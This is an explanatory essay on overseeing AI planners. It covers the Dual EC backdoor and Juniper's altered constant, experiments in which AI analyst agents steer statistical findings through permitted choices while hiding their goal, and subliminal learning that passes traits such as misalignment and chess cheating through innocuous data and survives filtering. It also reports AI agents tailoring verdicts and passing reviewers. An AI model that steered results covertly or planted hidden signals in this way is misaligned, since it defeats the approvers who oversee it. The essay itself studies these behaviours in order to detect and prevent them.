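In October 2004, John Kelsey, one of the two NIST employees listed as the standard's authors, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the method at a NIST workshop that July, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is the secret needed to predict the numbers. Johnson added that a standard public procedure could have generated Q instead, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he hadn't understood why this mattered. In an internal draft, he had asked someone with the right mathematical background, such as "one of the NSA guys", to check his text on Dual EC.

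Other experts did understand the weakness. Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom described it in a patent application in January 2005. Kelsey later recalled that Niels Ferguson of Microsoft had reported it that year to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which was preparing a parallel standard. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification, and that other users could reasonably generate their own.

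NIST added an appendix that explained how to generate different points but recommended against it. Its certification rules also required the supplied points, so a company that wanted a certified version of Dual EC had to use the ones the NSA had chosen.

Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow made the problem widely known at a conference in August 2007. They wrote in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door and that they didn't know whether the designer knew the secret number. That November, Schneier wrote in his essay *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST replied to him that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and left the method in place.

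### The case for deliberate design

On 5 September 2013, Ball, Borger and colleagues reported in *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* on documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. They wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the fatal weakness in a 2006 NIST standard. According to one memo, the agency eventually became the standard's "sole editor". The article doesn't name Dual EC, but it mentions that two Microsoft cryptographers found the weakness in 2007, which suggests that it means the flaw Shumow and Ferguson described. The office of the director of national intelligence responded that countering encryption was part of the intelligence agencies' job, but didn't address the standard.

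NIST immediately advised against using Dual EC. In April 2014, it removed the method from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). It completed the revision in 2015.

Emails and published documents establish that the NSA supplied the method and its points, and that it knew of the weakness by 2005. Nobody outside the agency has shown that it kept *d*. The argument that it did rests on the leaked memos and on a series of decisions that all made an attack easier.

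One of these came in March 2007, when NIST added one more update of the state after each request. Under the 2006 version, a user could mix extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request, which often broke the link between an output and the next state. The added update restored that link. Its official purpose was to protect earlier numbers if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have done that without helping an attacker. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a web page on the case, Lange noticed the revision only in January 2014.

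Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in its BSAFE software. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator. An NSA employee also co-wrote a 2008 proposal that would have made secure web connections reveal more random output. The stated reason was "cryptographic parity", a term the proposal didn't define. The extra output would have reduced the computation needed for an attack by a factor of about 65,000.

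Each decision could have an innocent explanation, and Project Bullrun presents a deliberate attack as another possible explanation. Together, the decisions and the memos make a strong case for a deliberate attack, but they don't prove intent. The mathematics shows only that whoever held *d* could carry out an attack. The attack was also practical. Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and others put their own points into several commercial programs, and against one version of BSAFE they recovered the state in about two seconds on 16 processors.

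### A changed constant in Juniper's devices

In December 2015 the network equipment company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software that runs its NetScreen devices. These devices encrypt traffic between networks. Outside researchers compared versions of the software to find out what had changed. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) collects posts in which one researcher offered the phrase "EC PRNG KAT failure" as a hint that the altered value was a constant in an elliptic-curve random number generator.

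*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs how an intruder altered Juniper's Dual EC generator. Juniper had used Dual EC since 2008 with its own Q. In 2012, someone with access to its source code replaced that Q and changed the expected answer in the built-in test to match. The generator needed no other changes. The new output was indistinguishable from the old, so measuring it could not have exposed the switch, and Juniper shipped the intruder's Q for about three years.

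Juniper had claimed two protections. The first was its own Q, but this helps only if nobody knows the matching *d*, and the company has never explained how it produced Q. The second was another generator that was supposed to process Dual EC's output before anyone saw it, but it never ran in the default configuration because two routines shared a counter. The laboratory that certified the product missed the fault, as did several experienced researchers who were looking for one.

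Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that the attack worked by buying a Juniper device, installing their own Q and decrypting connections from recorded traffic. They presume that the intruder knew the *d* for the new point, because the intruder would otherwise have had little reason to make the change. More than five years after the announcement, The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021) called the breach "an enduring mystery".

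Comparing the constant in each release with the one Juniper had chosen would have revealed the change at once. An approver can likewise record the details of the plan it accepted and check later versions against them. This catches substitutions, but it can't show whether the original choice was sound.

### Choosing constants in public

The procedure that the NSA rejected restricts how the designer originally chooses Q. The designer publishes a piece of text, called a seed, and applies a *hash function*, which turns any text into a number that looks random. That number becomes the first coordinate of Q. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the designer can't aim for a Q whose *d* is already known. Brown and Vanstone's application described this method and said that P must come from a similar procedure or be fixed beforehand. Shumow and Ferguson suggested either giving each generator a fresh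 random Q or dropping about half the bits of each output. Dropping those bits would leave an attacker with around 2¹²⁸ possibilities instead of 2¹⁶.

For Dual EC, it hardly matters who picks the seed. A designer could try a million seeds and get a million points, but would not know *d* for any of them. Who picks the seed matters much more when the designer wants a property that some fraction of results have by chance. If one curve in a million has a weakness that only the designer knows about, the designer can probably find one by trying a few million seeds.

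Several standards describe curves made from hashed seeds as "verifiably random". The BADA55 Research Team objects that a checker verifies only the hash calculation, which would also succeed if the designer had carefully picked the seed. To demonstrate this, the team produced about 250 such curves. Some used a stricter procedure, with a natural-looking number as the seed and a fixed rule for trying the next candidate. Perrin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *BADA55 elliptic curves*, estimated that even one of these had a property that arises by chance about once in 2¹⁷ (131,072) curves. The designer could still choose the details of the procedure. Seventeen harmless-looking yes-or-no decisions, such as which hash function to use or whether to count from zero or one, provide 2¹⁷ variants.

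The same thing could happen in the water-meter plan. Suppose the city lets the planner propose a public rule for picking one of the sixteen suppliers, and the planner can think of twenty reasonable rules that give unrelated results. The chance that at least one rule picks the planner's favourite is 1 − (15/16)²⁰, or 72%. The city can prevent this by fixing the rule before anyone knows the number it will use, such as the result of next week's national lottery.

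An unexplained constant can also have a harmless origin. The NSA supplied the seeds for an older and much more widely used set of NIST curves, published in 2000, and cryptographers wondered for years where the seeds came from. The usual story was that an employee had hashed a joke about deserving a raise. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the seeds came from timestamps. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure independently and confirmed that an ordinary random number function, started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998, produces them. The procedure also produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody has explained how the agency chose among them. There was also some freedom in choosing the start time, since a year has more than 31 million seconds, although several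 curves share a start time. The finding makes a hidden weakness much less plausible, but publishing the procedure in 2000 would have made the search unnecessary.

### From the NSA to an AI planner

Dual EC passed review at three standards bodies, and Juniper's altered version got past the company that sold it. But at least two groups of reviewers had found the problem by 2005. The method stayed in the standard because NIST wanted evidence that someone held the secret number, and NIST was very unlikely to get such evidence. Under the stricter test for plans, NIST would have asked whether any permitted choice of points was unacceptable. It could have answered that without knowing anything about the NSA's motives.

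As in the Westminster housing case, the evidence of motive came largely from written records, which a misaligned planner might not leave. But P and Q offered lasting access that nobody without the secret could detect, and few choices in an ordinary plan offer that. If a schedule favours some districts, for example, outsiders can at least measure the effects.

One case cannot show how often this kind of misuse happens. This one came to light through a leak, so similar cases may have stayed hidden, and the older NIST curves show that people can also suspect choices that had an innocent origin. The case also does not show that an AI system would attempt anything similar. Current models are capable of the mathematics. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* describes weaknesses that Claude Mythos Preview found and years of expert review had missed. But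 Anthropic's researchers were looking for those weaknesses and published them. The NSA's mission gave it a reason to want a back door, and only evidence from AI systems themselves can show whether a planner would have its own reason to want one.

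## Experiments on steering outcomes through permitted choices

Data analysis is convenient for testing how far an agent can move a result while following its instructions. Researchers can fix the question, the data and the quantity to estimate, much as an approver fixes the steps of a plan. The analyst still chooses which records to leave out, what to adjust for and which statistical model to use. If many analysts do the same task, the spread of their answers shows how much those choices affect the result.

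Competent people already disagree a great deal under these conditions. In *Many analysts, one data set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine did not. Their estimated odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the extra variables that an analysis adjusts for. The analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise and their peers' ratings of each analysis explained little of the spread. Someone who had approved the plan "test this hypothesis on this dataset" could have received either answer from an honest and capable team.

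### Nearly 5,000 runs of three fixed questions

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the human teams with autonomous AI agents. One of their three tasks reused the referee data. Another used a trial of programmers working with or without AI assistance to test whether assistance made the work take longer. The third used American election surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions that more closely match their stated ideology. Each agent received the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and had to finish with a verdict of "supported" or "not supported".

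The agents ran on four language models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from the Chinese Qwen family. The researchers gave each agent one of five *personas*, each describing an attitude to the hypothesis. A separate AI auditor read the full record of every run and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity.

| Persona | What the prompt told the agent | Runs the auditor rejected |
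|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | Nothing about whether it is true | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Find the strongest defensible support for it | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | Maximise the support, and don't mention the exercise in the report | 57% |

The auditor passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs. The negative and positive personas differed only modestly in how often they called a hypothesis supported. The gap between the negative and the strong confirmation-seeking personas was 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. The paper doesn't make clear whether those two figures include rejected runs, but it reports that removing rejected runs narrowed the gap without closing it.

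Part of the gap may come from looser rules. The confirmation-seeking prompts told agents to use one-sided tests, which accept weaker evidence for an effect in the expected direction, and not to correct for the number of analyses they had tried. An approver could forbid both, but the prompts also encouraged choices that are harder to forbid, such as citing data quality to remove extreme values whenever this strengthened the result.

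The strongest persona comes close to adversarial refinement, because the agent pursues a goal through defensible choices and leaves that goal out of its report. But the researchers' prompt told the agent to pursue the goal and not to disclose it. The experiment measures how far an agent can advance a goal within a fixed task. It provides no evidence that a model would bring its own goal to the task or hide one from the people who assigned the task.

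### Which choices moved the results

In the election surveys, the estimates ranged from negative to positive. They varied with the number of covariates, the type of regression, the treatment of different survey years and the method for calculating standard errors, which measure an estimate's uncertainty. In the programming trial, the agents differed in how they adjusted for differences between developers and tasks, and in how they handled recorded values of zero.

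Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) examined the referee task more closely in *ForkSCOPE*. They used language models to extract every decision from the code of 204 analyses by one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 19 by human teams. They found 317 points where analyses could diverge, 17 of them both common and seriously contested. The decision most closely associated with an AI analyst's verdict was how to calculate the standard error. In their statistical model, it accounted for nearly three times as much of the variation as the next decision.

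Someone who checks only the estimate can miss a choice that changes whether the effect is reported as significant. The referee data contain many records of the same players and the same referees. An analyst can treat the records as independent or allow for similarity among records of the same player, which often gives a larger standard error. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.30 either way. With a standard error of 0.12, the estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the analyst reports a significant effect. With a standard error of 0.18, it is only 1.67 standard errors from zero, and the analyst reports no significant effect.

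The agents chose their own methods, so an association between a method and a verdict doesn't prove that the method caused the verdict. The model also accounted for less than half of the variation in verdicts, and for only 29% when Balaji and colleagues tested it on analyses it had not seen.

Their results also suggest that an approver would struggle to list the free choices in advance. Bertran and colleagues had a fixed list of 21 kinds of decision, and a third of the 1,120 decisions extracted from these runs fit none of them. About 7% to 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report. This figure is uncertain because it roughly doubled when a different model did the reading.

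### How opposing beliefs became opposing results

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a belief but did not tell them to find support for it. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for welfare, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas and ran 20 agents with each, 160 in all. Every persona ended with the same request to analyse the data rigorously.

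An agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, looking at the results of each round before deciding what to try next. It then picked one of the 100 models as its main finding.

The agents reached different conclusions on all four questions, in line with the beliefs in their prompts. On the immigration question, they can be compared with 42 human teams with known views that had already analysed the same surveys. Each team estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. The gap between the two sides in statistical significance was about nine times as large for the agents as for the human teams.

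Miao and colleagues then randomly reassigned the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposing personas still differed by 0.8 percentage points. Since no real effect remained, that gap must have come from the agents' choices.

In the first of the ten rounds, agents with opposing beliefs produced nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap between their results widened steadily as each side tried different kinds of model, and again when the agents picked their main findings, with both stages adding substantially to it. Picking the main findings resembles the earlier calculation of what a planner gains by choosing its favourite from a long list, except that here the agent had also drawn up the list.

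For example, two agents each ran a simple regression and found that immigration was linked to slightly lower support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent negative effect. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to adjust for stable differences between countries. This was a reasonable basis for another analysis, and a reviewer would probably have praised it. The agent showed its bias by raising the objection only when it disliked the answer. The adjustment may not have helped it, because across all the analyses, adjusting this way made a positive result somewhat less likely.

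The most influential choice was how to measure immigration. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already in a country tended to give negative results, while those that used the number arriving tended to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents used arrivals more often, and the anti-immigration agents used the existing population more often. Even when the researchers prescribed both the measure of immigration and the measure of support for welfare, the steering continued, and a similar gap remained between the two groups' results.

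### What reviewers could see

Most of these opposing reports looked sound to reviewers. An AI reviewer from a different developer passed 137 of the 160, and it passed both sides of each dispute at similar rates. People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of the analyses, three people to each, and at least two of the three passed the analysis in 31 cases. These human reviewers didn't know that an AI system had done the work. Agreement among them was fairly weak, so another panel might have passed a different number.

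These reviewers saw only a summary of the one analysis that the agent selected, about as detailed as a published article, and nothing of the other 99. The auditor in Bertran and colleagues' experiment read the whole record, including abandoned attempts, and rejected more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs, compared with about a fifth of the others. That difference suggests an approver should ask for the record of what a planner tried as well as what it chose. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the confirmation-seeking agents had instructions to search aggressively, which gave their auditor more to find.

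Reviewing is hard even with access to the working files. For one benchmark, researchers secretly altered machine-learning codebases to change the findings. The best auditor's first suggested fix repaired the planted change only 42% of the time.

### Why the studies disagree about beliefs

Bertran and colleagues found that telling an agent what to believe had a modest effect on its verdicts, while instructing it to seek support had a large one. Miao and colleagues found that beliefs alone were enough to change the verdicts substantially. A third experiment, reported by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration surveys and came closer to Bertran's result. They ran two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times under each of three prompts. The first prompt was neutral, the second told the agent that it believed immigration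 strongly reduces support for social policies, and the third told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to that hypothesis.

The stated belief changed which methods the agents used but had little effect on their average estimates. The number of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but these increases could easily be due to chance. The instruction to select favourable results raised Claude Code's count from two to 18 and Codex's from three to five.

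Several differences between the experiments could explain their conflicting results. Miao and colleagues began every round with a reminder to "recall your perspective", and they made each agent look at ten sets of results before it chose a finding. Their agents hardly differed in the first round, so a one-round study would have shown that beliefs have very little effect. They also compared two opposite beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared a belief with no belief.

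The measures differ too. Miao and colleagues looked at the single estimate each agent selected. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, which leaves out the selection stage. They counted verdicts separately, but a verdict can stay the same when an estimate shifts a little. Bertran and colleagues relied mainly on verdicts. The three teams also used different models.

The reminders are the explanation that matters most for a misaligned planner. If the gap depends on them, a passing remark about what to believe is a weak influence, and Miao and colleagues measured the effect of persistent prompting more than the effect of belief. But a planner with a goal of its own wouldn't need reminding, so their design may be more realistic for that case. They tried scrambled data, a different agent and a fixed target, but kept the reminders in every variation. Removing only the reminders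 would help settle whether the gap depends on them.

Alizadeh and colleagues also found that Claude Code did most of its steering when it drew conclusions from its estimates. Under the instruction to select favourable results, the share of its estimates that were negative and significant rose only from 19% to 26%, while its verdicts of support rose from 10% to 90%. Someone who checked only the calculations would have found little wrong. Similarly, the planner in the water-meter plan could collect accurate figures on all sixteen suppliers and then write a summary that makes one of them look like the obvious choice.

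### Measuring how unusual a choice is

Miao and colleagues propose a statistic, the *m-value*, for judging whether someone may have selected a result from among many. It resembles the familiar p-value. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and gives the probability that, if there were no real effect, new data would produce a result at least as extreme. An m-value keeps the data fixed and gives the probability that a different reasonable analysis would do so. Let *t*₀ be the reported result, and let T be the result of an analysis drawn at random from the reasonable ones. Then

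m = 2 × min{ P(T ≤ *t*₀), P(T ≥ *t*₀) }.

The smaller of the two probabilities measures how extreme the result is in its own direction, and doubling it accounts for extremes in either direction. If people chose their analyses at random from the reasonable ones, m-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 5% would fall below 0.05.

Nobody can list every reasonable analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate the distribution with AI agents. They ran agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral personas on the immigration question, logged every model the agents fitted and kept the 4,392 that passed review. This cost about $100. They then placed 897 analyses by the human teams within that distribution, and 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. Among statistically significant analyses, the share was 40% for the human teams and 17% for the agents. Selective reporting would produce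 this pattern, although human experts might also have had good reasons for using methods that the agents seldom tried.

The same calculation works for the meter plan. Suppose voters in four of the eight districts are evenly split on next spring's vote, and the planner schedules those four first. Of the 40,320 possible orders, 4! × 4! = 576 do this, or one in 70. No order puts the four any earlier, so the m-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, and the city might reasonably ask for an explanation.

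That figure treats every order as equally plausible, which is wrong if the four districts also have the oldest pipes. The city needs to know which orders a competent planner with no interest in the vote would produce, and it could find out by having other AI systems draw up schedules. Copies of the planner would be a poor choice because, if they shared its goal, they would also put the divided districts first and make its schedule look ordinary. A model from another developer would be better, though using one may not change the result much where no goal is shared. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their distribution with a different company's agent, the two versions matched on 93% of the decisions about which human analyses fell below 0.05.

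The city must also know what to measure. It will calculate an m-value for the average date on which the divided districts get their meters only if somebody suspects that the vote matters. M-values don't help against signals, since an installation order that carries a message can be typical. A low value doesn't prove bad intent, because a planner that found something the others missed would also produce an unusual plan.

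A patient planner could avoid suspicion on each plan by always picking an option that was better for its goal than 90% of the alternatives. Each choice would then have an m-value of only 0.2. But the probability that ten unrelated choices all land in the most favourable tenth by chance is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. An approver who keeps records across many plans can therefore detect steering that they couldn't detect from any single plan, provided that the planner pursues the same goal in all of them and the approver has thought of that goal.

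### Committing to choices in advance

Researchers usually address selective analysis through *preregistration*, which means publishing the hypothesis, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reviews the replication crisis that made it popular. In a large 2015 project that repeated published psychology experiments, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than others. This may be because preregistration limits selective reporting, but more careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister.

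The immigration experiment gives a more direct reason to expect preregistration to work on AI analysts. The opposing agents hardly differed in the first round and diverged only as they saw results. If each agent had had to commit to an analysis before seeing any results, most of the gap might not have appeared. For the same reason, the city in the refinement example had the planner publish the order of the districts before seeing the household data.

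A commitment written by the agent may do little to constrain it. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans under the neutral prompt contained an explicit rule for reaching a verdict, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Only eight of 20 did under the instruction to select favourable results, and the researchers attribute the change in verdicts largely to the missing rules. But 18 of the 20 runs under that instruction reached a verdict of support, including at least six of the eight with a rule. Some of the rules were easier to satisfy. One run declared support using a new rule, introduced after it had seen the results, that counted how many estimates pointed in the right direction. An approver therefore has to set the rule, or at least approve it before the results exist, and then check that the planner used it.

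Agents can also run many more analyses than they planned. Claude Code's plans implied about 20 models per run, but it fitted 53 on average. Extra analyses are useful checks if everyone knows which analysis counts, but otherwise they give the agent more results to choose from.

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration form for researchers who run experiments on AI agents, covering choices that older forms didn't have to. Researchers would record the exact model version, the full prompts, the retry limit and how they handle refusals. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had tried beforehand, which matters because agents are so cheap to run. In the study by Miao and colleagues, a complete analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so someone with access to the data could run a hundred, pick a favourite and then preregister it. To illustrate the danger, Vaccaro tested in 2,430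 different ways whether first showing language models an irrelevant number affects their answers. Some versions found a strong effect, some found none, and some found the reverse.

Bertran and colleagues also tried giving agents a more detailed plan. They supplied one human team's documented method from the referee study, a description of ordinary length, and let the agents depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure, and the details the team had left out didn't change the conclusion. An approver would want to see the same test with agents that were trying to reach a different answer.

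### Preferences that nobody assigned

All the goals described so far came from a prompt. A model's habits in making the choices left open to it can also change results, even when it has no goal. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, different models given the same persona sometimes reached a given verdict at very different rates, especially on the referee data and the programming trial. Someone who wanted a particular answer could therefore make it more likely just by choosing the model.

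On the immigration question, Claude Code usually included the existing immigrant population and new arrivals in one model. None of the 342 human-built models in Alizadeh and colleagues' sample did this for the main analysis. Claude Code also restricted half of its runs to the 13 countries of an earlier study, twice the share of human teams that did so. Codex used the simplest kind of regression in 95% of its runs, and its models were much more alike than the human teams' models. These habits might have harmless origins, such as methods common in the training data, but they still push many separate decisions in the same direction when many people delegate to the same model.

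In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that language models consistently tended to pick options described by a language model over options described by people, a habit that favours AI systems as a group. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open-weight models, chose between products, academic papers and films. Nobody told them to prefer either kind of description. The experiment borrowed its design from studies of hiring discrimination, in which otherwise similar applications differ in a detail that should make no difference.

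A planner with this habit would favour meter suppliers that used a language model to write their bids. Every choice would satisfy the approved step, but suppliers that wrote their own bids would lose contracts for a reason that wasn't in the plan. The models in the experiment may have chosen AI-written text because its style was familiar or because it was clearer, so their choices aren't evidence of loyalty to other AI systems. The city could test for the habit without knowing its cause by having one system rewrite all sixteen bids in the same style and checking whether the planner's choice changes.

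## Experiments on hidden signals in permitted outputs

A language model can pass its preferences to a second model through output that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and a later version appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They trained one model, the *student*, to imitate the output of another, the *teacher*, a method called distillation.

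### Owls in lists of numbers

The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction) saying that it loved owls. They asked it to continue lists of random numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. The student began as the same model without the owl instruction. After training on the remaining lists, it chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did, according to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*.

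Training on any lists of numbers might change a model's answers about animals. The researchers therefore trained a control student on lists from a teacher without the owl instruction. They also found transfer through code and worked mathematics. In a more worrying version, they had trained the teacher to be broadly misaligned. Its number lists made the student misaligned too, even after they removed numbers with negative associations.

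The lists themselves reveal very little. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's lists from control lists. Given one list of each kind, it would pick out the teacher's about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

### Why the models must share a starting point

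*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the owl preference passed between models built on the same base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If the numbers had contained a message that any capable model could work out, the preference should have passed to the Qwen model too.

Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem to explain this. Suppose teacher and student both start with parameters θ₀, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Let the matrix J record how much each output on the training prompts changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. A student that takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's changes its parameters by

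η JᵀJΔ,

where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change shows whether the two point the same way:

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the trait has no effect on those outputs. The derivation doesn't depend on what the prompts are about.

For example, imagine a model with two parameters. Its preference for owls depends only on the first, and the number it outputs is twice the first plus the second. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its first parameter by 0.1, so its number rises by 0.2. With η = 0.1, a student imitating that number raises its first parameter by 0.04 and its second by 0.02, which increases its own preference for owls. In a model with a different internal arrangement, the same imitation could change parameters unrelated to owls.

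The theorem covers a single training step from the shared start. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls it a local statement that doesn't guarantee the direction of a whole training run. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had three spare outputs that stood for no digit. The student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of real digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing. About 78% of its training steps pushed it slightly towards recognising digits. When the researchers removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs just as well.

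The theorem also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, but a system prompt doesn't change them. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) help explain why the effect still occurs with a system prompt. They found that the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that training on the teacher's lists installs a similar vector in the student. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why transfer between them is weak.

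### An approved step that produces training data

Suppose the water-meter plan includes the step "write 10,000 practice enquiries for training the residents' chatbot, and check that they are accurate and never mention the vote". If the planner and the chatbot share a base model, the enquiries could pass every check and still give the chatbot the planner's preference about the vote, because the checks cover what each enquiry says and the preference is in slight regularities across thousands of them. The reader of a signal in the district schedule would need to know a code, but the chatbot only needs to be trained on the enquiries.

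A planner can pass on a preference without intending to. Nobody asked the owl teacher to send a signal when it continued the lists, but its instruction shifted everything it wrote, including the numbers. In the terms used for the refinement paradox, the preference leaks without a mole. If an approver finds a planner's preference in a model trained on the planner's data, the approver has learned something about that preference, but not that the planner tried to spread it.

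### How far the effect extends

Van der Weijden and colleagues replicated the effect in two open models, Qwen and Gemma, but found almost none in a third, Ministral. The effect also varied greatly by trait. After training on lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, Qwen named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But lists from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name those animals. Chess moves transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers did.

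The same team expected shorter numbers to weaken the effect. A list of one-digit numbers can carry only a third as much information as a list of three-digit numbers, but it transmitted preferences more strongly. The team suggests that using fewer distinct symbols concentrates the signal. Restricting a planner to a narrower format may therefore not weaken hidden signals.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found tighter limits on subliminal learning. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the originals unchanged. It also depended on context. In one setting, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt.

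Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA is probably too strong. The digit networks showed it without LoRA, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) saw a trait transfer when they trained all of a language model's parameters, although it usually faded later in training. Even an effect confined to LoRA would matter to the many customers who fine-tune models through services that use it.

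Transfer is often imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how much training raised the probability of each of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. In 75% of the tests, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher favoured. A teacher that favours emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a teacher's hidden traits can show up more clearly in the student when the student trains on more data. With 1,000 examples, only two of 16 animal preferences gained more in the student than every alternative, but with 40,000 examples 14 did. When the teacher had a malicious system prompt, AI judges rated 11% of the student's answers unsafe after 10,000 examples and 34% after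 40,000, compared with 2% for a control. A city that tested a chatbot trained on a small pilot dataset could therefore approve data that cause trouble at full scale. Transfer is much easier when the teacher and student share a starting point, but Dong and colleagues also found some noisier transfer between model families after subtracting the effect of control data.

The original researchers called the traits they studied simplistic, as Nature Asia reports, and Dubiński and colleagues tried more complex ones. They made a teacher cheat at a computer chess task in which the model could win only by tampering with the game. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untrained model and at most 7% for students of ordinary or randomly altered teachers. But this student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next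 piece of text, which contain much more information than the numbers alone. Another test used ordinary text, which is closer to an approved plan. Training a student on answers to unrelated instructions, written by a teacher that was good at counting letters, raised the student's accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 60%.

### Filtering, rewriting and mixing the data

An approver who suspected a trace might ban the symbols that carry it. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tried this with 16 traits and six kinds of output. They found the character that a teacher used more often than a neutral model did, banned it and generated the data again. In 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, another character then became overused. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, except that no model was searching for a way around the ban. The teacher's preference affected many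 characters at once, so banning one still left others affected.

The bans still helped somewhat. The widest one left the outputs of a raven-loving and a snail-loving teacher 81% as different as before, but it cut the transfer to students to a quarter of its previous level. Kim and Choi also halved the transfer by altering the small part of the teacher's network that wrote the trait into its output, and the teacher could still write ordinary numbers. This requires access to the model's internals, which a city buying a planner as a service probably wouldn't have.

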